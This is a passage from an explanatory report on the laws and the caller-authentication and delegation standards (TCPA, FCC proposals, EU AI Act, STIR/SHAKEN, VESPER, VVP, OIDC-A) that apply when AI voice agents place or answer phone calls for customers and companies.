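The Telephone Consumer Protection Act of 1991 restricts calls that use "an artificial or prerecorded voice". On 8 February 2024 the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates US telephone services, announced a unanimous ruling that AI-generated voices count as artificial under the Act, according to Orrick's *FCC ruling determines AI calls are subject to TCPA regulations* (2024). Telemarketers therefore need written consent before calling with an AI voice. This applies even if a live employee controls the voice, according to Inside Global Tech's *FCC confirms TCPA artificial or prerecorded voice restrictions apply to AI technologies* (2024). CallSphere (2026), a vendor of voice agents, says each call without consent costs $500 to $1,500, with no overall cap.

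Federal telephone law is less strict about disclosure than about consent. The Congressional Research Service's *Combating Robocalls and Robotexts* (2026) explains that every artificial-voice message must identify the caller at the beginning and give a contact number. An AI agent that phones a consumer in the US must therefore say which company is calling, but federal telephone law does not require it to disclose that it is a machine.

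The FCC proposed to change this in August 2024. *Implications of Artificial Intelligence Technologies on Protecting Consumers From Unwanted Robocalls* (2024) would require callers using an AI-generated voice to say so at the start of each call, and companies asking for consent to artificial-voice calls to explain that these may include AI calls. The FCC also asked whether callers should play a special tone. A tone at a pitch that phone lines carry well would survive compression much better than a watermark, and an answering agent could recognise it in a fraction of a second.

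The proposal exempts people with speech or hearing disabilities who call using an artificial voice from the consent and identification rules. This would protect the caller with motor neurone disease whom every detector misjudges. The proposal doesn't cover answering agents, because the 1991 Act applies only to outgoing calls. Tech Newsday reported that Starlink's agent introduces itself as an AI, but no federal telephone rule requires it to.

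By May 2026 the FCC had not turned the proposal into a binding rule, according to CallSphere. In September it adopted new rules under the same law on how people withdraw consent, and the rules took effect on 25 November. The National Law Review's *FCC Adopts Overhaul of TCPA Consent Revocation Rules* (2026) notes that a company may now require particular opt-out methods, such as a key press, if it discloses them clearly on each call.

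### The petition on political calls

In August 2026 the Club for Growth, a conservative advocacy group, asked the FCC to let political groups call mobile phones with AI voices without prior consent. Rouzer's *Stop Efforts to Greenlight AI Robocalls Ahead of the Midterms* (2026) reports that each group could make at most three calls in 30 days and would have to stop within ten days of being asked. Rouzer's organisation, the National Consumer Law Center, objected that a limit on each caller would mean little because so many campaigns and committees could call. The Club for Growth's president argued that the law should protect a conversation with a voter at least as well as a delivery update, which companies may already send, according to ABC News' *FCC considers allowing more political robocalls before midterms* (2026).

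The group also argued that these were not robocalls, because a person starts each call and an AI agent then conducts the interview (CNA's *Conservative anti-tax group seeks FCC approval for AI robocalls*). The argument matters outside politics too, since Grok Bot users approve each call before the software takes over. The FCC left the question unresolved and could return to it after the midterm elections. On 20 October it announced that it did not intend to propose such a change before then (Cole, 2026, *FCC Making 'Zero' Plans To Ease Political Robocall Rules*).

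### Bills in Congress

The U.S. Senate's *QUIET Act* (2025) would do by statute roughly what the FCC proposed. Anyone who makes a robocall that uses AI "to emulate a human being" would have to disclose the AI at the beginning of the call. The bill sets no separate fine for failing to disclose, so existing penalties would apply. It would double the maximum fines when a caller uses AI to impersonate somebody with intent to defraud. Unlike the FCC's proposal, it has no exception for people who speak through a synthetic voice. Senators Curtis and Blumenthal introduced the bill on 4 December 2025, and Congress Docket's *QUIET Act* (2025) lists no action since its referral to committee that day. The bill and its House version will lapse if they aren't enacted before this Congress ends in January 2027.

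A different bill would cover AI agents that answer calls. As described in the Office of Sen. Ruben Gallego's *Keep Call Centers in America Act of 2025 Section by Section* (2025), it would require companies to disclose AI at the start of any customer service contact and to transfer the customer immediately to a person in the US on request. A breach would count as a violation of the Federal Trade Commission Act, and companies would have to certify compliance every year. Starlink's agent would meet the disclosure requirement but might not meet the transfer requirement, since it offers a scheduled callback to customers who want a person.

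### State laws

California's 2019 bot law prohibits using a bot to mislead a person about its artificial identity in order to sell something or influence a vote. Clear disclosure removes the liability, and the state can seek up to $2,500 per violation under its unfair competition law. CallSphere warns that the bot law can apply to voice agents, but the statute defines a bot as an automated online account, so it is doubtful that it covers ordinary phone calls. Since 2025, another California law has required anyone who uses automatic dialling equipment to play a prerecorded message in an artificial voice to first have a natural voice disclose this, with a fine of up to $500 per violation. That law may not cover an agent that composes its sentences during the call, since it is not clear that such an agent is playing a recording.

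Other states regulate how businesses deal with consumers, whatever the channel. Utah requires a business to disclose that it is using generative AI when a consumer clearly asks, and can fine it up to $2,500 per violation. Maine requires notice whenever a chatbot, including one that speaks, might lead a reasonable consumer to think it is human, and treats failure to give notice as an unfair trade practice. The Future of Privacy Forum's *2026 Chatbot Legislation Tracker* (2026) lists nearly 100 chatbot bills introduced in the states this year.

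### Article 50 of the EU's AI Act

Article 50(1) of the EU's AI Act requires the provider of an AI system that interacts directly with people to design it so that they learn they are dealing with an AI, at the latest when the interaction begins, unless this is already obvious. Article 50(2) requires the provider of a system that generates speech to mark its output in a form that machines can detect, using a method as robust as is technically feasible. A spoken announcement does not excuse a provider from marking the audio. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

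Under the Act as adopted in 2024, Article 50 applies from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed giving systems already on the market until 2 February 2027 to add the marking, but it proposed no delay to the duty to inform people. The marking deadline for older speech generators therefore depends on the final amending law.

### Which rules reach a customer's agent

| Rule | Company's agent calls a consumer | Company's agent answers | Customer's agent calls a company |
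|---|---|---|---|
| FCC rules in force | Consent, and caller's identity | No | Identity, on the wording; consent depends on the line |
| FCC's 2024 proposal | Must disclose AI | No | Unclear |
| QUIET Act (bill) | Must disclose AI | No | Must disclose AI, on the wording |
| Keep Call Centers in America Act (bill) | Customer service contacts | Must disclose AI | No |
| Utah and Maine laws | Yes, in consumer dealings | Yes, in consumer dealings | No |
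| EU Article 50(1) | Yes | Yes | Yes, if a person answers |

Under the 1991 Act, whether an automated call needs consent depends on the number dialled. The Congressional Research Service notes that the law protects businesses mainly against automated calls to their mobile phones, so a customer's agent needs no consent to ring an ordinary office line. Calling a plumber's mobile does require consent, although advertising the number is arguably an invitation to call it. Calls to a company's toll-free number may require it too, because the company pays for them and the Act also protects services for which the called party pays. But a company that publishes the number for its customers would have a hard time arguing that it never agreed to their calls.

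A call with a cloned voice seems to count legally as a robocall even if the caller didn't use an autodialer, though the Congressional Research Service suggests otherwise. The law that Orrick quotes restricts calls made with an autodialer *or* an artificial voice, and the QUIET Act keeps the same "or". The bill exempts equipment that needs substantial human intervention, but only under its autodialer test. A Grok Bot user who approves every call would therefore still be making a robocall and would have to disclose the AI.

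The FCC's proposal is less clear. Its definition covers any outbound call to "a called party", which could be a telephone company, while its explanation refers to calls that interact with consumers.

In Europe, the disclosure duty falls on the provider, so it applies even when the caller is a private customer. A call-centre employee is a person, so the agent must tell them it is an AI. If another AI agent answers, there is nobody to inform under Article 50(1) until the call reaches an employee, but the duty to mark the audio still applies.

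### Honest callers disclose, and fraudsters don't

Critics of disclosure rules are largely right that a thief who phones the telephone company about somebody else's account will break them. The thief is already committing fraud, and one more offence adds little risk. Many illegal callers are abroad, and the government has a poor record of collecting telephone fines. According to the Congressional Research Service, the FCC referred nine robocall cases to the Justice Department between January 2018 and November 2023, and the department actively pursued collection in two.

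Liability works better on businesses that can be located and have something to lose. After the 2024 robocalls that imitated President Biden's voice, the FCC proposed a $6 million fine for the consultant responsible, according to The Straits Times' *Schumer urges US regulator to reject conservative group’s bid*. Lingo Telecom, which carried the calls, agreed to pay $1 million and to check its customers more thoroughly. A disclosure duty can put similar pressure on calling platforms. If mainstream platforms build in an announcement that users cannot remove, a thief who wants to pass for a human customer has to find another tool. A thief who doesn't mind the announcement can keep using those platforms, so the company receiving the call should never relax an identity check because a caller disclosed that it is software.

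The stronger argument for disclosure is that it separates out the honest agents, which are probably the majority. Suppose that 69 of 1,000 callers are AIs, the share in Observe.AI's sample, and that 55 of them declare themselves. The telephone company can send those 55 to a queue with suitable questions and no listening puzzles. The timing model's flags then become less reliable, because only 14 of the remaining 945 callers are AIs. The model would flag about 11 of those AIs along with 47 people, so fewer than one flag in five would be correct, compared with about half when nobody declares. A company that introduces a declared-agent queue should therefore become more cautious about acting on flags for everybody else.

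The queue works only if customers benefit from using agents that identify themselves as AI. If most companies come to refuse or block AI callers, as some already do, customers will choose agents that don't identify themselves, and a disclosure law will mostly punish people who obey it. Senator Mark Warner's AI AGENT Act addresses this problem for websites. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) explains that large platforms would have to admit authorised agents "on the same terms as a user". In return, agents would have to show valid authorisation, according to a summary of the draft from the Office of Sen. Mark Warner (2026). The bill covers online platforms rather than phone lines, but a telephone company can offer the same bargain voluntarily by giving declared agents a route that can resolve a billing dispute.

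### What the two agents should say

The calling agent in the example could open like this:

"Hello, I'm an AI assistant calling for your customer Maria Lopez about a $60 charge on her bill. Her call-back number is 202-555-0142. I can discuss the charge, but she has to approve any settlement. Can you help me, or should I use another line?"

The first few words would satisfy a rule that requires disclosure at the beginning, and the name and number meet the FCC's identification rule. An employee can learn from the sentence about settlements not to treat the agent's agreement as the customer's. These are all only claims, and the company still has to check that Maria Lopez sent the agent.

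The answering agent might begin: "You've reached the telephone company's AI assistant. You can ask for a person at any time. Are you calling about your own account, or are you an assistant calling for a customer?" A customer who speaks through a device can truthfully say the account is their own. If an agent declares itself, the system notes this in the call record and puts the call in the right queue, but the agent's request for a $60 credit still goes to a member of staff.

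## Verifying the phone number and the organisation behind a call

The calling agent's greeting included a name, a reason for calling and a phone number. The telephone company can often check the number before anyone speaks, and newer systems can also provide some information about the organisation behind it.

Older phone networks could not verify the number or the organisation behind a call. The equipment that places a call also supplies the number the recipient sees, and nothing stopped a caller from supplying a different number, which is called spoofing. Some spoofing is legitimate, as when a business shows its main line instead of the line it is calling from, but a fraudster can also use it to show a bank's number. US phone companies now counter spoofing with STIR/SHAKEN, a system of signed caller ID. STIR (Secure Telephone Identity Revisited) is a set of standards from the Internet Engineering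 Task Force (IETF), which writes the internet's technical standards, and SHAKEN is the phone industry's specification for applying them.

### How a phone company signs a call

Suppose that Maria Lopez has her home line with the telephone company and her mobile with another firm, and phones about the $60 charge from the mobile. The FCC's *Call Authentication Trust Anchor* (2026), a notice of proposed rules from May, describes the sequence that follows:

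1. Her mobile company decides how much it can vouch for and records the decision as an attestation, a grade of A, B or C.
2. It writes a short token, known as a PASSporT, with her number, the number she dialled, the time and the grade, and signs it with a private key.
3. It puts the token into the SIP message that sets up the call, together with the web address of a certificate that contains the matching public key.
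4. Any carriers in between pass the message along with the token inside.
5. The provider at the receiving end fetches the certificate, checks the signature and compares the token with the call.

Every carrier on the route can read the token, although the notice refers to encryption. The signature only makes changes to the number or the grade detectable. Most companies rely on their phone provider for the last step and have to ask it to pass on the result, but the telephone company in the example is its own provider.

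The signature's reliability depends on controlling who can sign. A provider needs a certificate from one of 11 approved authorities, and to get one it must first obtain a permit from a central administrator, currently the company iconectiv. Certificates expire, so the provider must periodically present the permit again. It may hire another firm to do the signing, but the provider must choose the grade itself and the firm must use the provider's certificate.

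### What A, B and C mean

The grades come from the industry's SHAKEN standard. With an A, the provider asserts that it put the call onto the network, that it knows its customer, and that it has verified the customer's link to the number shown. With a B, it asserts only the first two. A business's calls might get a B if it buys outgoing calls from one provider and shows a number that it rents from another. A C means only that the call entered the signed part of the network through this provider, which does not know who started it.

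All of this concerns the provider's direct customer, who may not be the person the call is made for. If Maria used a calling service that buys its phone lines wholesale, the originating provider's customer could be the service, and an A attestation would not cover Maria.

An A also doesn't show whether the call is honest. A fraudster who rents a number under a real company name can get an accurate A. In its October 2025 proposals, the FCC worries that consumers will take a green tick on their phones as a promise that the call isn't a scam (Federal Register, 2025).

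### Where the chain breaks

The token travels only over networks that use SIP. Older exchanges use different signalling that cannot carry it, so one old link can strip the signature from a call that began and ended on modern equipment. According to slides from the IETF working group's July meeting, the IETF has published a way around this, RFC 9888. The originating provider sends the token separately over the internet, and a provider further along the route looks it up there, so both have to take part.

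Roughly two in five calls arrived signed in 2024, according to counts that TransNexus, a vendor of phone-network software, publishes from providers that use its products. The counts cover only part of the network, and recent public figures are scarce, so the current share is uncertain. If it is still close to that, a company that refused unsigned calls would turn away most of its customers. A company can get a better figure from its own call records, and should check the share separately for mobile, landline and foreign callers before it makes any rule about missing signatures.

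Calls from abroad arrive through a gateway provider, the first US company to handle them. It usually knows nothing about the caller, so it signs the call with a C. If a call from Maria's number has a C, someone may be spoofing her number, or Maria may be calling from abroad.

Careless or dishonest grading is the most damaging of these failures, because the signature is still valid. The FCC cites a filing by TransUnion, a credit bureau that also sells caller-identification services, which found that the ten providers TransNexus ranked as the most prolific sources of robocalls had signed 89.4% of their calls with an A. Some of those grades were probably accurate, since robocallers can rent numbers like anyone else, but an A still doesn't distinguish these providers' calls from Maria's.

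Another company, Numeracle, told the FCC it thinks this happens because originating carriers earn money from the volume of calls, whether or not the calls are honest. A small number of carriers seem to be responsible for most illegal calls. In calls analysed by ZipDX, a conferencing company, 25 carriers accounted for 80% of the illegal ones and 45 for 90%. Every provider must file with the FCC's Robocall Mitigation Database, and other providers may not take calls directly from one that hasn't. Keith (2026), in *FCC Cuts Off 8 Providers for Ignoring Robocall Traceback Requests*, reports that the FCC removed eight companies from the database on 13 November, bringing the total since January 2025 to more than 1,400. Almost 11,000 were on file in April.

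### What the FCC has proposed

In October 2025 the FCC proposed that whenever a phone company tells a customer's handset that a call has an A-level attestation, it must also send the caller's verified name. Phone companies could still choose to show neither the attestation nor the name. The FCC asked whether to require them to send the name using Rich Call Data, described below. It also proposed labelling calls from abroad and banning foreign callers from showing US numbers that aren't theirs. The FCC's reasoning is that consumers miss calls they want because they don't answer unidentified callers. In one survey cited in the Federal Register text, 78% of respondents had missed an important call in the past month for this reason. Companies that answer every call don't have this problem, so the proposal would help them mainly by pushing providers to collect verified names.

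In April 2026 the FCC asked for comment on what originating providers should have to find out about new and renewing customers, and on requiring them to verify that information, keep it and recheck it later.

The May notice targets providers that let illegal calls through. A provider would have to vet every company that sends it traffic, collecting a real street address, the names of owners with 10% or more, and any investigations in the past five years. It would also have to monitor the traffic and cut off companies that turn out to be bad. The FCC says it is stricter with providers than with customers because there are far fewer of them, under 11,000 compared with 471 million retail phone connections in the US in mid-2024. The notice would also write the A, B and C criteria into federal rules, require the provider that serves the caller directly to choose the grade, and forbid providers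 from accepting unsigned calls over SIP.

None of these proposals appears to have become a rule by early December 2026. State attorneys general have urged the FCC to move quickly and to set penalties, according to WGMD's *Attorney General Brown Joins Push For Stronger Robocall Protections*. Under the May notice, the vetting rules would take effect at least 12 months after publication of a final order, so they would not take effect before December 2027 even if the order were published this month.

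On 19 November the FCC voted to bar several Chinese telecom firms from direct access to US phone numbers (Phillips, 2026, *Fed up with robocalls?*). Internet phone providers, including those that already have direct access to numbers, will also need new security certifications for that access (Telecompaper, *FCC adopts new robocall rules; allows prisons to jam mobile phones*).

A September proposal may matter more for AI callers. Mondaq's *FCC Proposes Major Expansion Of The Robocall Mitigation Database* explains that dialling platforms, cloud providers and call centres could all count as voice providers and have to file in the database. A firm that places calls for AI agents would probably be covered, and would then have to document how it vets its customers.

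### Adding a name to the number

Even if call signing worked perfectly, the telephone company could verify a caller's number but not the caller's name. In a proposed new charter, the IETF working group on STIR acknowledges that the system authenticates a call and the right to use a number but provides no way to identify who holds that right.

Rich Call Data, which the IETF published as RFC 9795 in 2025, adds fields to the signed token for a caller's name, a logo and a reason for the call. For a logo stored on a website, the token can include a hash, a short fingerprint of the file, so that nobody can swap the picture unnoticed. The issuer of a signing certificate can also restrict the names that its holder may use. Otherwise, the name is only as reliable as whoever signed it. If a provider let a customer type "First National Bank" into a form and signed the result, the signature would be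 valid even if the name was false.

A calling platform could use the reason field to announce that the caller is an AI assistant, and an answering system could read this before picking up. Unlike a watermark, the announcement would survive phone codecs, but nobody verifies what the field contains.

*VESPER* (Wendt and Śliwa, 2026) proposes tying an organisation's phone numbers to its web domain. Unrelated bodies assign phone numbers and register domains, so proving control of one proves nothing about the other. Under the proposal, an organisation proves to a certification authority that it controls its domain, using the automated procedure by which websites get their certificates. It also presents a token from the phone company that assigned its numbers, confirming its right to use them. The authority checks both, issues one certificate that lists the numbers and the domain, and enters it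 in a public log. The organisation can then sign its own calls.

An attacker who hijacks only the domain or only the number cannot obtain such a certificate. The log doesn't prevent an authority from issuing one by mistake, but it lets the real owner of the domain or number notice. Outside a phone call, the same key can sign a separate proof of the right to use a number. Businesses currently prove this with letters of authorisation, which nobody can check by computer or reliably revoke.

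VESPER checks the domain behind a call, but Wendt and Śliwa leave the legal identity of the domain's owner out of scope. A fraudster with a real number and a domain that resembles a bank's could therefore pass every check. They also allow an organisation's staff and automated agents to use its number without being named in the certificate, so a call from a hospital's billing clerk and one from its AI agent would verify identically. That is sensible if the organisation is responsible for both, but a relying party that wants to know which one is calling has to ask. Private customers get little from VESPER, since most have no domain.

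### The Verifiable Voice Protocol

*Verifiable Voice Protocol* (Hardman, 2026) goes further than verifying a domain. Hardman works at Provenant, which developed the techniques behind the protocol (VVP). In a January draft, he argues that existing systems base trust in a caller on the phone company's signature alone, with no supporting evidence that anyone else can examine. He adds that these systems differ from country to country and cope badly with call centres that phone on a brand's behalf.

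VVP separates the party that answers for a call from the party that places it. The accountable party is whoever has the right to the number, and the originating party runs the system that sends the call out. When a shop hires a call centre, the shop is accountable and the call centre originates. The accountable party prepares a dossier in advance, a file of signed credentials that can cover its legal identity, its right to the number and the brand, and its permission for the call centre to sign. Each call then carries a small token that links to the dossier. These are the fields in the March draft, with the values from Hardman's sample:

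| Field | Sample value | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| alg | EdDSA | Signature method. The only permitted alternative is one designed to resist quantum computers |
| typ | passport | Marks the token as a PASSporT |
| ppt | vvp | The kind of PASSporT |
| kid | A web link | The identity and key history of the system that signed |
| orig | A French number | The calling number. Only one is allowed |
| dest | Another French number | The number called |
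| card | A brand name, a chatbot link and a logo | Optional brand details, which the dossier must support |
| goal | negotiate.schedule | Optional purpose, in a form that software can read |
| call-reason | "Schedule the next appointment", in French | Optional free text that nobody can verify |
| evd | A web link | The dossier |
| origId | A random identifier | Optional reference, as in SHAKEN |
| iat | A time | When the originating party issued the token |
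| exp | 30 seconds later | When the token expires |
| jti | A random identifier | Optional serial number of the token |

If a token includes a goal for the call, the dossier must contain proof that the accountable party has authorised the originating party to place calls for that purpose. For example, if a shop hired a call centre only to arrange deliveries, a call from the centre with a sales goal would fail verification. Hardman discourages the free-text reason field because it cannot be checked this way.

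The token's lifetime is short to prevent replay, in which somebody copies a valid token and uses it for another call between the same two numbers. Hardman recommends 15 seconds, about the time it takes to route a call and make the phone ring, and forbids anything over 60. His own sample uses 30. The token therefore covers only the start of the call. Peter Yang's bot spent 25 minutes on the line with Comcast, and on a call like that a different person or program could take over after the first minute without affecting any signature. The same is true of STIR/SHAKEN.

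A receiving system first checks the times and numbers against the actual call, and then the signature against the signer's key at that moment. Hardman estimates that these checks give about the same assurance as existing systems. The system then opens the dossier, checks each credential back to an authority it trusts, looks for revocations, and confirms that the originating party had permission and that the accountable party has a right to the number. Finally, it applies the receiving company's own rules, such as whether the company accepts calls with that goal. The whole process can take several seconds from scratch, though the system can store the results for a dossier it has seen before. Because the key history has timestamps, an auditor can work out months later whether the token would have passed on the day of the call.

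VVP can also verify the organisation that receives a call, and Hardman mentions AI in describing this use. The organisation can send back a token that links to its own dossier, which may show that it has delegated authority to a call centre or an AI. The delegation can carry limits, such as the hours during which the AI may take calls. The telephone company could use this to prove that its answering agent speaks for it. That would protect Maria, because fraudsters publish fake customer-service numbers, and an agent that found one on the web would read her account details to a thief. The IETF's solution to this problem, connected identity, is now RFC 9970, and VESPER uses it.

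The March draft has no AI-specific provision for the calling side. Its general rules would still fit Maria's agent in principle, since the accountable party can be an individual. She could authorise the calling service to sign for her number for a stated goal, perhaps only during business hours. This would let the service place calls but not accept a settlement. She would also need a dossier, which ordinary phone customers don't have.

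The GSMA, the trade association of mobile operators, has been testing this kind of calling in a project called Open Verifiable Calling. Operators taking part can show that the tokens work across borders, but an ordinary call may also cross other carriers, which might drop the token. The key figure in any trial report is therefore how many tokens arrived intact on such routes.

### Objections in the working group

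The STIR working group considered both VESPER and VVP in April 2026, according to the IETF's *Minutes interim-2026-stir-01* (2026). Jon Peterson of TransUnion, who co-wrote the standard for the token, was the main critic of both.

In an email the previous October, Peterson (2025) had argued that VVP mostly duplicates what already exists. He would put its information into Rich Call Data or the signing certificates. He thought most of the problems it addresses would disappear if the organisation using a number signed its own calls, which STIR already permits. He also advised against VVP's way of sending proof back to the caller, because connected identity covers that. In April he added that if VVP meant businesses signed calls instead of phone companies, it would conflict with the law in most countries, where phone companies answer to the regulator.

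In his brief replies in the minutes, Hardman presented VVP as a bridge between STIR and the people working on decentralised identity, and stressed that its evidence can still be checked long after the call. His draft answers the regulatory point better, because a phone company can keep signing calls and use the VVP dossier as its grounds for giving an A. That would leave the company accountable and give it firmer evidence than a customer's word. It doesn't answer the charge of duplication, though the dossier's evidence about delegation and purpose goes beyond a signed name and logo.

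In July the group settled on charter text that keeps authority over numbers with those who assign and route them. Trust models in which unrelated parties can vouch for a number are out of scope, according to IETF (2026) minutes that AI software drafted and people lightly edited. VVP lets each receiving company decide which authorities to believe, so its development will probably have to happen elsewhere, unless its evidence about numbers comes from the bodies that assign them. However, one participant confirmed that the charter allows more than one way of identifying callers.

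VESPER fits that charter better, partly because its designers had cut it back. Early versions included digital wallets and zero-knowledge proofs, which Wendt and Śliwa describe in *VESPER Profile* as "a lot of spaghetti on the wall". At the April meeting, Peterson asked how VESPER differed from Rich Call Data signed by a third party. Wendt answered that the domain strengthens trust in the link between the organisation and the number. By July, Peterson agreed that binding the two tightly had strong security properties.

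He and Russ Housley, one of the group's chairs, still objected to letting organisations write changeable facts about their numbers into certificates, such as a notice that a number never makes outgoing calls. An authority is supposed to vet what a certificate contains, but these entries would be the holder's own claims. The group moved that part into a separate document so the rest could go ahead, and planned to consider adopting VESPER once the new charter took effect.

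In *Mahesh Jethanandani's Block on charter-ietf-stir-02-00*, a member of the IETF's steering group then held up the charter over missing details and commented that it did not discuss how identifying callers would affect privacy. Privacy is a minor concern for a bank's outgoing calls. But if a system attached a verified legal name to every call, each plumber and restaurant Maria rang would learn who she was, so a version for private customers would need to let her choose whether to be identified.

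### What each system proves

| System | Who signs | Right to the number | Identity | Purpose of the call |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| STIR/SHAKEN, grade A | Caller's phone company | Yes, on that company's word | Not shown | No |
| STIR/SHAKEN, grade B | Caller's phone company | No | Not shown | No |
| STIR/SHAKEN, grade C | First provider able to sign | No | Unknown | No |
| Rich Call Data | Phone company or a third party | Depends on the accompanying grade | Name and logo, on the signer's word | Free text, unverified |
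| VESPER | The number's holder | Yes, from whoever assigned it | Web domain | Only through added Rich Call Data |
| VVP | The system that places the call | Yes, from the dossier | Legal identity, from the dossier | Yes, if the token includes a goal |

STIR/SHAKEN is the only one of these that a US company can expect to see on a large share of its calls. None of them records whether a person or a machine is speaking. Signing happens during call setup, before any speech, and the signer has no reason to know who or what will speak.

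### When an agent calls from its user's own number

If Maria uses Grok Bot's December feature to have it call from her own number, the call starts with the provider that carries Grok Bot's calls, not with the mobile company that assigned her the number. The grade depends on what that provider accepts as a verified link between its customer and the number. If it accepts a code that Maria typed in during setup, it can sign the call with an A. A stricter provider would give a B, because it did not assign the number and its direct customer may be the calling service rather than Maria.

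The provider of the temporary numbers that the bot used in November may have assigned them itself, in which case they would clearly qualify for an A. A telephone company that ranked calls by grade alone could then trust an unknown temporary number more than Maria's own.

Even if the December call arrives with an A, the caller could be Maria on her mobile, her agent doing what she asked, or her agent doing something she never asked for. It could also be a thief who once talked her into reading out the verification code and can now make calls that show her number until the service checks again. Or a thief could have persuaded her mobile company to move her number to a new SIM card, in which case the company would sign an A in good faith for the wrong person.

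If the signing company graded the call honestly, the A rules out the simplest attack, in which a stranger types Maria's number into a dialler. Parloa's guide advises skipping identity questions when the number matches, which is safer here than on an unsigned call but still too lenient when the caller may be software. The company can reasonably use the signature to find Maria's account, so that the calling agent doesn't have to recite her details, and to note a billing dispute on it. Before the answering agent reads out anything from the account or issues even the $20 credit it could give on its own, the company needs some sign from Maria that she sent the caller.

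## Verifying whom an agent acts for

Maria Lopez could give that sign in several ways. She could tap a button in the telephone company's app, give her agent a code to read out, or sign a digital document for the agent to present. Each of these is a proof of delegation, evidence that a principal has granted an agent some authority. Companies rarely needed such proof when customers phoned for themselves, so call centres have few tools for checking it.

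Many customers currently skip the proof and give agents their passwords, a practice that *Back to the Future*, an August post from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), describes as common. The company then sees an ordinary login by Maria and records everything the agent does as her actions. If she later denies agreeing to something, nobody can show whether she or the agent agreed to it. NIST considers consumers' agents harder to deal with than a company's own, because the company receiving the request has little or no control over the agent's identity.

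### What a grant has to record

In a November webinar, Marie Eichholtzer of the World Bank listed what every grant of authority should record, according to Biometric Update's *World Bank, ITU: Digital ID cannot yet establish what AI agents are authorized to do*. She was advising governments, but the list suits a telephone company equally well:

| Item | In Maria's case |
|---|---|
| Principal | Maria, the account holder |
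| Grantor | Maria herself |
| Actor | Her calling agent |
| Permitted acts and limits | Discuss and dispute the $60 charge, but accept no settlement |
| Individual or joint | Maria can decide alone |
| Validity and status | Until 6 p.m. on Friday, unless she withdraws it |
| Further delegation | One calling service may act for her assistant |

The last row is easy to get wrong. With a tool like Dial Bot, Maria instructs an assistant and a separate firm's software makes the call, so a grant that forbade any further delegation would stop the call. A grant with no limit on delegation would let the assistant pass her authority to anyone.

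Status is the hardest item to check, because a signature shows that Maria agreed at some point but not that she still agrees. Eichholtzer described three ways for a service to check a grant. It can look up a record it keeps itself, ask an authoritative outside source, or accept signed evidence that the agent carries. Signed evidence works without a connection, but the service then learns of a withdrawal only if it also checks a list of cancelled credentials or if the evidence expires quickly.

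Eichholtzer also rated existing government systems as strong at authenticating the person who approves an action and partly able to establish whom an agent acts for. The ability to confirm that a specific action falls within the agent's authority is still "to be built".

### Identifying the agent and its operator

Some designs start by identifying the agent. Under *Workload Authorization Grant* (Carleton, 2026), a proposal from Anthropic, the platform that hosts a customer's agents gives each one an identifier that it never reuses. When an agent needs access to another company's system, it presents a statement signed with a key that the platform holds for that customer's group of agents. The receiving company decides once whether to trust that key, and if it does, it can recognise every agent in the group.

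*AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* (Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues, 2026) treats an agent as a workload, meaning a piece of running software, and applies standards that companies already use to identify their own programs. Each agent gets a unique name and a private key, and proves its identity by signing with the key, so copying the name is not enough to impersonate the agent.

This kind of identifier gives the telephone company somebody to complain to and lets it block one misbehaving agent without blocking everyone who uses the same platform. It is less useful when agents share it. At an IETF meeting in July, Karthik Rampalli described systems in which a main agent starts several helpers that all use its credentials, so every request appears to come from the main agent. Even if each helper had its own identifier, the telephone company would not know that Maria had sent any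 of them.

### One token, claim by claim

OpenID Connect is the standard behind many "sign in with" buttons. A login server checks who the user is and sends the website a signed ID token, a short list of facts called claims. *OpenID Connect for Agents (OIDC-A) 1.0* (Nagabhushanaradhya, 2025) proposes extra claims for AI agents. It is one engineer's proposal, not a standard of the OpenID Foundation, which maintains OpenID Connect.

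Suppose that Maria's calling service issued such a token for the call about the $60 charge. The first four rows come from ordinary OpenID Connect, and the values are invented:

| Claim | Example | Status | Use to the telephone company |
|---|---|---|---|
| iss | The calling service's login server | Standard | Whose signature to check |
| sub | agent-7f3 | Standard | The agent that the token describes |
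| aud | The telephone company | Standard | Rejecting tokens meant for others |
| iat, exp | 2:00 p.m., 2:30 p.m. | Standard | When the token starts and stops being valid |
| agent_type | assistant | Required | Little |
| agent_model | The language model's name | Required | Little |
| agent_version | The model's version | Recommended | Tracing a fault later |
| agent_provider | The calling service | Required | Whom to hold responsible |
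| agent_instance_id | run-5521 | Required | Telling this run of the agent from others |
| delegator_sub | assistant-41 | Required | Who most recently delegated authority |
| delegation_purpose | Dispute a $60 charge | Recommended | What the call is for |
| delegation_constraints | Accept no settlement | Optional | What the agent may not do |
| delegation_chain | Two steps, described below | Optional | How authority reached this agent |
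| agent_capabilities | Speech, keypad tones | Recommended | How to communicate with it |
| agent_trust_level | Verified | Optional | A rating, worth as much as its issuer |
| agent_attestation | Signed evidence about the software | Recommended | Spotting altered software |
| agent_context_id | dispute-0614 | Recommended | Linking calls about the same dispute |

"Attestation" here means evidence about where the agent's software came from and whether anyone has altered it. It is unrelated to the phone companies' A, B and C grades.

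In the first step of the delegation chain, at 1:55 p.m., Maria (user-88213) would give her assistant (assistant-41) permission to read the bill and dispute the charge. In the second, at 2:00 p.m., the assistant would give the voice agent permission only to dispute the charge. Nagabhushanaradhya sets out seven checks for such a chain. The telephone company checks that the steps are in time order, that it trusts whoever issued each one, and that the recipient of the first step is the grantor of the second. It also checks that no step grants more than the grantor had, so a second step that added permission to change the address would fail. It then enforces any constraints, verifies the signatures if the steps have their own, and applies its own policy, such as a maximum number of steps. If the steps have no signatures of their own, the company must rely on the server that issued the token for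 the accuracy of the whole chain.

A token can satisfy OIDC-A and still be of little help to the telephone company. The required agent claims cover the agent's type, model, provider and instance, and the party that delegated to it. In this example that party is the assistant, so Maria appears only in the optional delegation chain. All the claims about what the delegating party authorised are only recommended or optional. A company that adopted the format would have to require the purpose, constraints and chain from its callers.

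The larger problem is who issues the token. The calling service knows Maria as user-88213, which does not link her to an account at the telephone company. It also cannot tell whether she is allowed to dispute charges on that account, so it cannot properly check that each grant stays within the grantor's own permissions. The telephone company can solve both problems by issuing the token itself after Maria signs in on its website. OAuth, the widely used standard for giving one application access to another, already works this way.

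### Credentials that the customer signs

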